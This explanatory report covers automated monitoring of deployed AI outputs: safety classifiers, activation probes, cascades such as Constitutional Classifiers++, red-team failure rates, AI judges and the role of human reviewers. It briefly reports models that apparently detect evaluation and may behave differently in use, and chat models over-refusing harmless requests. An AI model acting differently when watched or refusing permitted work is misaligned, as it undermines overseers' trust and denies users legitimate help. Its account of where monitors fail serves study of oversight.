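# Automated monitoring of AI outputs and human confirmation of its labels

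## What output monitoring is and how it is measured

Output monitoring measures what an AI system produces once people are using it, to find harm, change or malfunction. Companies that run chatbots and image generators leave most of this work to software, because their staff could read only a small fraction of each day's outputs. The software flags some cases and usually assigns each a category, severity or priority. A person may then confirm that label, change it, or never see the case. How the whole process works determines whether human confirmation adds anything and which labels should wait for it.

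### From a conversation to an action

In the spring of 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he meant to kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her in the car park of her gym. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on the Palm Beach Post, reports that OpenAI's software flagged the conversations and passed them to the company's reviewers. OpenAI reported the man, and the FBI sent the logs to the county sheriff about six days before the arrest. Detectives compared the logs with text messages he had sent the woman. He later took a plea deal, as CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* reported.

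OpenAI described the general order of these steps in *Our commitment to community safety*, published on April 28, 2026. Automated detection comes first. It uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material) to check what users write and do. A safety classifier is a program that scores how likely a text, image or action is to break a written policy. If the score passes a set threshold, the case is flagged.

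The April post includes no sample score, but OpenAI also offers outside developers a free classifier, separate from ChatGPT's internal monitor. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes its output as an overall yes or no, plus a yes or no and a score for each of 13 categories. The category is a pre-classification, a label that software gives a case before any person has judged it. The Florida messages would fit these categories awkwardly. The nearest are threatening harassment, violence, and illicit advice that involves violence, and none is simply "planning to attack someone", so a label can be a rough fit even when nobody has made a mistake.

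Next, trained reviewers read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI includes this step because software may detect a worrying signal but miss intent or nuance. The reviewer can find a violation or a risk of violence, escalate the case for closer investigation, or dismiss or deprioritize it as low risk. Dismissing a case that the software marked as a violation overrides the software's label. A user with a confirmed violation can lose their account, with a right of appeal. In rare cases OpenAI notifies the police, under criteria that do not require the user to have specified a target, means and timing.

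OpenAI does not say in that post whether reviewers see the software's category or score while they read. This matters because judging a conversation first and then comparing the result with the software's label is a different task from starting with the label and looking for reasons to disagree.

### Known harms, change and the unfamiliar

In the Florida case, a program recognised a likely breach of an existing rule against threats of violence. This is the most familiar kind of monitoring, and safety classifiers are the tools that do it. They need a policy and, usually, labelled examples, and they detect only the kinds of content that the policy covers.

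Other problems can't be detected from a single conversation. For example, a chatbot might refuse twice as many medical questions in the week after an update. Each refusal may look defensible, and the increase becomes visible only by counting refusals over thousands of conversations and comparing the result with last month's count. This is drift, a change over time in the inputs, the model's behaviour, the monitor or the standard people use to judge outputs. Detecting it requires a baseline and a statistical test.

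Anomaly detection looks for unusual cases or patterns that do not match any known category of harm. For example, a chatbot might start adding the same unexplained string of characters to the end of its answers, which no policy or classifier category would cover. Software can flag the pattern as unusual, but a person has to work out what it is.

Human confirmation has a fairly clear meaning only for classifiers, where a reviewer can check one case against one rule. A drift alarm concerns a whole population of cases, so there is no single case to confirm. Anomaly detectors flag cases without assigning them a category, which leaves the reviewer no label to agree with.

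Companies test their models before release, and OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) places monitoring last in a sequence that starts with pre-training, post-training and pre-release evaluation. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects reasons why testing cannot replace monitoring. Tests mostly run in controlled settings, and a model can respond differently to the same input on two occasions, so a model that passes a test can still fail in use. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. OpenAI's April post adds that a message can look harmless on its own but worrying as part of a pattern across several conversations, which a test made of single prompts would miss. Tests also cannot include uses that people think up after the launch,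 though what monitoring finds can be added to later tests.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Take 1,000 conversations, with invented numbers. Careful reviewers have read every one and decided that 50 break the policy. The monitor flagged 100.

| | Breaks the policy | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that truly break the policy (here 50 of 1,000, or 5%). Recall is the share of true violations that the monitor flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Precision is the share of flags that are true violations (40 of 100, or 40%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags (60 of 950, or about 6%). People often confuse precision with the false positive rate. A reviewer would find that 60% of the flagged cases are harmless, even though the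 monitor flags only about 6% of harmless cases. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, precision falls as violations get rarer.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the monitor gets right, is nearly useless here because this monitor scores 93%, while one that never flagged anything would score 95%.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. If the operator raises the score required for a flag, the monitor might flag only 40 conversations, 28 of them real violations. Precision rises to 70% and recall drops to 56%, so reviewers waste less time but the monitor misses 22 violations instead of 10. A developer can compare classifiers without choosing a threshold by plotting precision against recall at every setting and reporting the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI lists areas for its public classifier ranging from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637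 for threatening harassment, one of the categories closest to the Florida messages. Part of that gap may come from how many examples of each category the test set held.

Published figures from working monitors are scarce, and they measure different things. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse, which Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) describes as giving each image a score to guide human reviewers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) lists results from early partners. At the company fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is a measure of precision. SafetyKit measured recall, finding that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. At invideo AI, one in four flagged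 cases led to a ban, but this rate is neither precision nor recall because it also depends on when the company chooses to ban.

OpenAI's headline comparison was that the new tool would flag 48% fewer images than its existing one while finding about as many abusive images, and that a flagged image was therefore about twice as likely to be abusive. In the table, cutting the flags from 100 to 52 while keeping the same 40 true ones would raise precision from 40% to 77% and leave recall unchanged.

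An average detection rate can also hide differences between groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, since the makers of competing tools release no such figures and nobody can tell whether those tools do better. Without such numbers, an operator has to guess where to set the threshold and where to send reviewers.

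All of these measures depend on ground truth, the judgement treated as correct when someone scores a monitor. In the table, it came from reviewers who had read all 1,000 conversations. Operators almost never have such a complete review. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes expert human review that happens only when a classifier flags possible abuse. That kind of review fills in only the top row of the table. It can yield a precision, but the 10 missed violations would go undetected unless someone also read a sample of what the monitor didn't flag, or tested the monitor on material whose status was already known.

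The top row has a subtler problem. If reviewers see the software's label before they decide, and tend to go along with it, their confirmations will raise the measured precision even though the monitor hasn't improved. The reliability of the 72% at fal therefore depends on how independently the reviewers made their decisions.

### What a label does

Operators sometimes describe their labels as human-ratified, meaning that a person confirmed them. What this amounts to depends on what the label is for.

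Some labels are used only for triage, to set a case's place in the review queue. Google's Content Safety API, one of the tools listed in OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, classifies images and videos and assigns each a priority for review. These labels take effect as soon as the cases are sorted. A reviewer who opens the top case and agrees with its label has ratified that label, but not the decision to place another case far down the queue. Confirming the order in advance would require someone to read every case, which is the work the queue is meant to save. For a queue, "human-ratified" can therefore mean at most that people regularly check samples from the bottom.

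Other labels trigger an action. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a monitor around the image generator that checks the finished picture before the user sees it and blocks it if it breaks policy. If a person had to agree to each block, every suspect picture would wait for a reviewer. A permanent ban can wait for review much more easily. It therefore matters whether a person reviews the case before or after the action. Appeals come after, and they catch only wrongful actions, because nobody appeals against a harmful output that the monitor let through. Actions that the operator can undo fall in between, such as the 24-hour pause that OpenAI now attaches to ChatGPT's warnings about child abuse material.

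A label can also become a record, such as an entry in a user's file, a report to the authorities or a line in published statistics. A person usually has time to check the label before it is recorded, and has more reason to, because later readers may not be able to see the conversation. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported to the FBI over alleged plans to kill his son. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer argues that investigators received only the farmer's queries, without ChatGPT's replies. A reviewer's confirmation is worth little to later readers if the record omits the context the reviewer relied on. Published totals need context too. The figure of over 200 referrals came with no count of the conversations behind it, no earlier quarter for comparison and no number of arrests or charges.

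Review records can also become training data for monitors. OpenAI trains its public classifier partly on real-world data labelled by experts. If an operator reuses reviewers' verdicts in this way, the next monitor also learns from labels the reviewers approved without careful checking.

Some providers make human review a condition of access. To get OpenAI's new image classifier, an organisation must have a way to review flagged content and report it to the US clearing house for such reports, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). This guarantees that review is possible, but not that anyone looks closely.

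### What practitioners found missing

Nobody has yet settled how these parts should fit together. The best survey of the gaps is NIST AI 800-4, a study by Rao and colleagues that the US standards agency, NIST, published in March 2026. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops that the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025. The workshops had 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium, respectively. NIST AI 800-4 puts the total at over 250, though these counts add up to 216. The study lists what informed people thought was lacking in mid-2025, based on notes rather than recordings, and does not measure how common each problem is.

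The authors sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operations: does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good?
- security: is it safe from attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and directives?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

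Output monitoring spans more than one of these categories. Drift belongs to functionality, while a flagged threat could fall under security or compliance. The paper acknowledges that the categories overlap.

Attendees complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against", and some did not know what to measure. Others wanted agreed baselines and limits on how far a system may stray from its baseline before somebody steps in. One pointed out that it is often unclear what the plan is once an anomaly turns up. Good ground truth was also missing, because labels for live cases tend to come late, cost a lot or never arrive. Without them, there is often no reliable way to decide whether an output was correct, let alone whether a flag was.

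Human involvement was another bottleneck. Attendees mentioned the cost of keeping a human in the loop, and one asked how human annotation should interact with a model acting as judge. Rao and colleagues list a general version of this question among their open questions on method: "How to balance and integrate automated monitoring and human-validated monitoring?" Their discussion of methods does not take it further. The closest related point there is that an attendee wanted to know "the Goldilocks" between automated testing and human red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its faults, but that question is about testing, not about who confirms a label.

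## How safety classifiers read AI outputs

### From a written policy to a score

Developers usually use examples to turn a rule such as "no help with fraud" into something a program can compute. They write the policy, collect or generate texts that violate it and texts that don't, label each one, and train a classifier to score the violating texts higher. After training, most classifiers run without the policy text and rely only on patterns learned from the examples, so they are likely to miss kinds of violations that the examples didn't cover.

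*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes how the company built a small open classifier that checks users' prompts before a chatbot answers. The company wrote 46 policies, 29 for harmful content and 17 for harmless content, and divided them into 2,940 subcategories. It then generated about 1.26 million example prompts. Each harmful subcategory is paired with a harmless one that has the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a different intent.

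To stop classifiers from learning shortcuts, Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built pairs of prompts that differ by only a word or two. If every training example that mentions banknotes describes a crime, a classifier can do well just by spotting the word. In one pair, the first prompt asks which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes at home, and the second asks the same about stage money. A program that counts suspicious words will give the two almost the same score.

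The right label also depends on which rule applies. Another of Wu and Wei's datasets pairs the same text with a clause it breaks and with one it doesn't. A classifier trained on one organisation's policy can therefore do badly under another's. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested five ready-made classifiers on a new question, whether a response goes along with a malicious request. Between 6% and 50% of their flags were correct. After further training on examples labelled under the new definition, that share rose to between 58% and 75%.

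Most classifiers first compute a raw score, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), then converts it to a value between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of 2 becomes 0.88. A value of 0.88 rarely means that 88% of cases with that score are violations, because developers often train on a much higher share of violations than real traffic contains. Mishra and colleagues, for example, raised the harmful share of the training data from under 4% to 20% for some of their classifiers.

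### Kinds of classifier, from cheap to expensive

The checks that need the least computation use no machine learning. Hash matching is fast and rarely reports a false match, but it can't recognise a picture that a model has just generated. A blocklist flags listed words and phrases, and its typical error is to flag a word without regard to its meaning. Trained systems make this error too. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes the chat model Llama 2 declining to explain how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, because it could not help harm a living being.

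An activation probe also costs very little to run. For each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which encode information about the text so far. A linear probe reads those numbers instead of the words:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and the constant, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. For example, if the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 1.5, 0.5 and −2, and the constant is −0.5, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73. A real probe does the same with thousands of activations, using weights learned in training.

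The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only this last sum. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this takes about 377,000 operations per token for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many. But only someone with access to the model's internals can use a probe, so a business that rents the model over the internet usually can't. Every new model also needs a newly trained probe.

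A separate trained classifier avoids both problems because it reads plain text. It is usually a small language model trained further on labelled examples. HaloGuard, for example, comes in versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Averaged over seven public benchmarks, the smaller version flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. The larger version flags 3.5% of harmless prompts. These are the developer's own results, and they cover only prompts because this release doesn't classify responses.

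Reasoning models are the most expensive classifiers to run. They read the policy each time they classify something, so an operator can change the rule by editing a document instead of relabelling thousands of examples. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open models that write out their reasoning before giving a label and let the operator set how much they reason. Reviewers can read that reasoning, but a persuasive explanation may make them more likely to accept a wrong label.

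Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still did better than these flexible models on complex tasks. The technology outlet TechInformed adds that the flexible models can be too slow and need too much computing power to run on everything. They make most sense for a new policy with few labelled examples, or for the small share of cases already picked out by a monitor that uses less computing power.

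### What the classifier reads

A prompt alone can make a safe exchange look harmful. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model refuses and offers help with the user's own network, while another starts listing steps. A classifier given only the question must score both exchanges the same, so it either flags the refusal or misses the harmful answer.

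To find out how often this matters, they gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful response from any of the models. Across 41,944 prompt-response pairs, the prompt's label matched the response's label 50.46% of the time, hardly better than chance. Most of the mismatches were prompts labelled malicious that got safe responses. Part of the mismatch arises because some of the datasets use "malicious" for attempts to override a model's instructions, whether or not the content requested is harmful.

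An output can also be misleading when read without the user's question. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Yes, two tablets should be enough for his weight." That is ordinary advice if the user asked about worming a dog, but dangerous if the user asked about secretly sedating a flatmate.

Reading the prompt and output together solves both examples. Cunningham and colleagues call a monitor that does this an exchange classifier. They compared one with an older system that used separate classifiers for prompts and outputs, and paid red-teamers to attack both. The older system had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts, while the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. Its failure rate was roughly half as high, though two failures are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run, because a larger model had to read the outputs.

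A monitor can score an answer once it is complete or while it streams. The complete answer provides more evidence, but by then the user may already have read the harmful part. Mishra and colleagues found that classifiers given 30% of a response reached about 85% to 95% of their full-response performance, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a system that combines the two approaches for two of the three models it covers. If a classifier that reads the model's activations detects signs of harm, the system pauses the text while a separate check determines whether to block the answer.

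Training a probe to score unfinished text is difficult because the labels cover whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations share a harmless opening, but only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 0.5 throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues give more weight in training to the tokens where the probe's harm score is highest, so the probe can still score the opening as harmless. They also average the score over 16 consecutive tokens so that a single odd word can't stop an answer.

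Some harm shows only across several conversations. OpenAI's system card mentions automated systems that look for patterns across them, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes giving monitors more context for accounts the company considers high-risk. A longer history also contains more innocent material that can look suspicious. OpenAI warns that its checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. When the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the system may ask the user, rather than a trained reviewer, to review the action.

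### Cascades and Constitutional Classifiers++

Running the best available monitor on every output would be expensive, and most traffic is harmless. A cascade runs a cheap monitor on everything and a better one only on what the cheap one flags. Because a flag at the first stage only triggers a second check, the operator can set that stage's threshold low and tolerate many false alarms. The danger is that the cheap monitor will miss a violation, since the output then never reaches the better one.

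The most detailed public account of a cascade built for a commercial chatbot is Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic's researchers published in January 2026. It covers one narrow area, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guards the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It works as follows:

1. As Claude writes, a linear probe reads its activations and keeps a running average of the harm score.
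2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues and no other classifier runs.
3. If the score passes the threshold, a separate classifier, trained from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange.
4. The system combines the two raw scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the separate classifier 0.45.
5. If the combined score is too high, the system refuses. Otherwise the answer goes on.

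Cunningham and colleagues tested this system in a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, meaning that it scored real traffic without controlling what users saw. For every 100,000 requests, the probe escalated about 5,500 (5.5%) for a closer check, and the full system would have refused about 50 (0.05%).

An earlier version of the cascade used a small language model as its first stage, at about a third of the cost of the second, and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the first adds 0.33 on average and the second 0.10, for a total of 0.43. The first stage accounts for over three-quarters of that total. Replacing the small model with a probe makes the first stage almost free, and escalating 5.5% of traffic brings the total to about 0.055. This is roughly an eightfold saving, which matches the reduction the paper reports.

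| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the older safeguard's cost, not of the cost of running Claude. The paper's headline comparison is with the original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to computing costs. The final cascade's 0.05% refusal rate is a large improvement on that 0.38. However, the older system in the table refused only 0.073%, and the final cascade refuses slightly more than the two versions before it, though it clearly costs less to run.

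A refusal rate differs from a false positive rate because it also counts correct refusals. If a system refuses 50 of 100,000 requests, all 50 refusals could have stopped real attempts to build weapons, or all 50 could have been mistakes. Somebody would have to read the refused exchanges to find out.

The final system also held up best under attack. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. The probe probably helps because it makes different mistakes from a text classifier. On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Used alone, the probe nearly matched the Haiku-based classifier at catching harmful exchanges, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it trigger refusals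 by itself.

GPT-5.6 has a similar arrangement, according to the security company NeuralTrust. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then decides whether a response breaks the policy. Unlike Anthropic's probe, which screens for harm, OpenAI's classifier screens for topic, so it would send a biology student's homework to the reasoning model.

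Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a cascade without a separate model. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts as a linear probe and can add terms for combinations of activations:

s = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ + …

The first term is the ordinary linear probe. The second multiplies activations in pairs, so it can detect cases where two activations indicate harm only when they occur together. Later terms use groups of three, four and five. The program computes the first term and converts it to a score. If the score is clearly high or clearly low, the program stops. Otherwise, it adds the next term and checks again.

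This takes little compute and needs no second model, but the measured gains are small. On a test set of harmful and harmless prompts, the full polynomial beat a linear probe by between 0.04 and 1.35 points of F1, a 100-point measure that combines precision and recall. Scores changed much more when the data was new. For one model, the linear probe scored 97.8 on held-out examples from the training collection and 88.0 on the separate test set. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained polynomial classifiers on one dataset and tested them on four others, where their average F1 was only about 14 to 41. Their task was harder than the one Oldfield and colleagues had designed for, since the classifier had to predict from the start of a response whether the finished text would be harmful.

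For a second check, the polynomial does further computation on the same activations, so it may repeat a mistake that stems from them. Anthropic's cascade adds a model that reads the text, which takes more compute than the polynomial's check but provides new evidence. Oldfield and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, with a language model as the last stage.

Neither design tells a developer in advance how many labelled examples a new probe will need. Wu and Wei addressed this in October 2026 by training probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels. They measured error as the chance that a probe ranks a random harmless example above a random violating one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. With plenty of labels, the error settled at a floor that depended on the size of the model under watch. For probes of the Constitutional Classifiers++ type, separating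 true statements from false ones in the Qwen2.5 models, the floor was

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters. Doubling the size cuts the floor by about 14%. With D labels, the expected error is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an error of about 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.10 with 100,000. The first 9,000 extra labels reduce the error by about 0.18, compared with about 0.04 for the next 90,000.

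The constants change with the task and the model family, so a developer has to fit them on smaller models first. Predictions made this way came within 0.02 of the measured error for the next larger model in 72% of cases. The formulas also help developers choose a probe design. For a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, a simpler probe that reads only the last token did better than the Constitutional Classifiers++ probe with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and worse with more. But Wu and Wei's datasets contain equal numbers of violating and harmless examples, so a low error there doesn't guarantee good precision on real traffic, where violations are rare.

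### When AI judges disagree

All these scores depend on someone knowing the right answers. Researchers with millions of outputs to label increasingly use an AI judge, a language model that labels another model's outputs in place of a person. In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas published an audit showing how much the results can depend on the choice of judge.

The audit collected more than 7.1 million prompt-response pairs covering 21 open models. Two judge models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, labelled each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The audit then measured over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe response.

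The judges agreed closely on over-refusal, with a correlation of 0.990 between their results, where 1 is perfect. For Llama-3.1-8B, on a benchmark about hate speech, their estimates of the rate were 8.61% and 8.71%. On harmful compliance the correlation fell to 0.356, and their estimates for the same model were 0.11% and 1.12%, a tenfold difference. Harmful compliance was rare in many models, and small differences near zero can easily reorder the results. This may explain some of the drop in correlation, but it doesn't explain the tenfold difference.

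Refusals have a familiar form, so a judge can often recognise one from its opening words, but judging harm requires deciding how much is too much. The judges disagreed most over responses with a partial disclaimer, indirect help, or a safety warning followed by an answer, and people could reasonably disagree about those too.

A monitor's score depends on how strict the judge is. In an invented example, a lenient judge labels 11 of 10,000 responses harmful, and a strict judge labels 112 harmful, including the same 11. A monitor flags 60 of the strict judge's 112, including all 11 that the lenient judge labeled, and nothing else. It has 100% recall and 18% precision against the lenient judge's labels, compared with 54% recall and 100% precision against the strict judge's. The operator might therefore raise the monitor's threshold after seeing the first result but lower it after seeing the second.

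A score based on one judge therefore measures agreement with that judge. If the same judge also labelled the training data, the classifier may have learned the judge's mistakes, and the test will count them as correct. Al Hasan and Biswas recommend using judges from different model families. Averaging two judges' results would still hide the problem, so it is more informative to report both results and have people read a sample of the disagreements.

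Leaving out disputed cases makes a test cleaner but easier. Wang and colleagues kept only responses on which three AI judges agreed, so their results are weak evidence about borderline ones. Relabelling can instead bias the score. Astroware AI examined HaloGuard's remaining errors and concluded that most of the apparent misses were mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. That may be right, but a developer who reviews only the cases its product got wrong will find the label errors that lowered its score and not those that raised it.

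Human labels don't remove the uncertainty. Mishra and colleagues had two people label the same 1,050 exchanges, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge's kappa was 0.83 with one person and 0.67 with the other. The judge agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, which supports using it for bulk labelling but doesn't settle which exchanges should count as harmful.

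### Language, context and unclear rules

If most of the Tamil examples in a classifier's training data are harmful, the classifier may learn to treat Tamil itself as a sign of harm. HaloGuard's developers tried to prevent this by including both harmful and harmless examples in each of 46 languages. Their headline error rates of 4.3% and 9.5% are averages over benchmarks, so they may not hold for an operator whose users mainly speak Tamil.

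Other evidence on language is limited. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* includes a test in several languages, but that test measured the models as chatbots, not as classifiers applying a policy. Al Hasan and Biswas used only English prompts. An operator can fill this gap only by having speakers of each language label a local sample, including cases the monitor did not flag.

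Mentions of particular groups can cause similar errors. In the same audit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.6% of harmless prompts overall. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage. The opposite error also occurred, with the Indian model Airavata giving harmful responses to 9% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group. These figures are for chat models' own responses, not for separate monitors, but Al Hasan and Biswas cite earlier research in which toxicity classifiers treated the names of groups as signs of harm.

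In some fields, legitimate and harmful requests look alike even to an expert. A security engineer testing a company's network may ask the same question as an attacker planning to break into it. OpenAI reports that the safeguards on its GPT-5.6 Sol model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on earlier models, but acknowledges that the new safeguards also hinder harmless users. OpenAI lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a much narrower policy, so an operator shouldn't expect the same rate for cybersecurity.

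Vague policies cause errors that better classifiers can't fix. Wu and Wei's formula fit the policy-violation task worst of their six tasks. They suspect the labels were noisy because they came from a mix of human votes, existing categories and AI judges. If the people who wrote the training examples interpreted a clause differently, the classifier learns a blend of their interpretations, and its score for a borderline case partly reflects their disagreement.

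Giving the policy directly to a reasoning model avoids the blend, but the model must still interpret the policy's wording. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by supplying several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the model was right under every one. According to Maginative, the larger version met this standard for 46.3% of inputs, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. The standard is strict, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score about 47%. The results are from October 2025, and newer models may do better. Still, when an operator applies many policies at once, a good share of cases will likely carry at least one wrong label, even if each policy works fairly well alone.

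## Setting alarm thresholds when violations are rare

### Why most flags are false

Even a monitor that seldom errs on harmless conversations will flag mostly harmless ones if real violations are rare enough. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect. Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Of all conversations, a share πr are violations that the monitor flags, and a share (1 − π)f are harmless conversations that it flags. Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives the precision:

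precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

A hypothetical chatbot service has 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 10,000 breaks the policy. Its monitor has 95% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate. It flags 950 of the 1,000 violations and about 50,000 of the 9,999,000 harmless conversations, so its precision is about 1.9%.

Better recall would barely improve precision. A monitor that caught every violation would have a precision of 2.0%, while halving the false positive rate would raise precision to 3.7%. For half of its flags to be correct, the monitor could flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless conversations.

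The invented rates are close to real ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thinking. Those figures are for what users write, so harmful replies should be rarer still if the model handles most such messages well. The 0.5% is also plausible, since Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

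This problem often doesn't show up in test results because developers build test sets with many violations. On a test set that was half violations, the hypothetical monitor would have a precision of 99.5%. *Baszta* (2026), a report on a Polish safety classifier, cites precisions of 11.4% and 31.6% for two other classifiers on real user traffic, where a few percent of inputs were harmful. Those figures may be low partly because the two classifiers had broader policies, under which some of the flags counted as false were correct.

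The base rate is usually a rough estimate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible rates. In its example, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 47.6% if 1 case in 100 is an attack, but 8.3% if 1 in 1,000 is. An operator can also raise the base rate by checking only requests where violations are most common, such as those to transfer a large sum.

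### Adding a second monitor

If a review takes five minutes and a reviewer reads for six hours a day, one person can handle 72 cases a day. The hypothetical service would need about 708 reviewers on duty every day, and they would be reading harmless conversations nearly all of that time.

A cascade reduces this load. Suppose that its second monitor keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones.

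| | Violations | Harmless | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first monitor | 950 | 49,995 | 1.9% | 708 |
| Kept by the second monitor | 855 | 1,000 | 46% | 26 |

The queue shrinks to about 1,855 cases. Overall recall falls to 85.5% (95% × 90%), so the service misses 145 violations a day instead of 50.

These figures hold only if the second monitor performs as well on the first monitor's flags as it did in testing. Suppose its developer measured the 2% false-positive rate on ordinary harmless conversations. In use, the only harmless conversations it receives are the unusual ones that the first monitor wrongly flagged, such as crime fiction or a nurse's question about overdoses. If it also flags 20% of those, about 10,000 false flags remain, precision drops to 8%, and the service needs 151 reviewers.

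AI monitors seem to share many of their mistakes. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested AI judges and a rule-based filter on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. They both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rule-based filter missed 13.4%, but it and one of those judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

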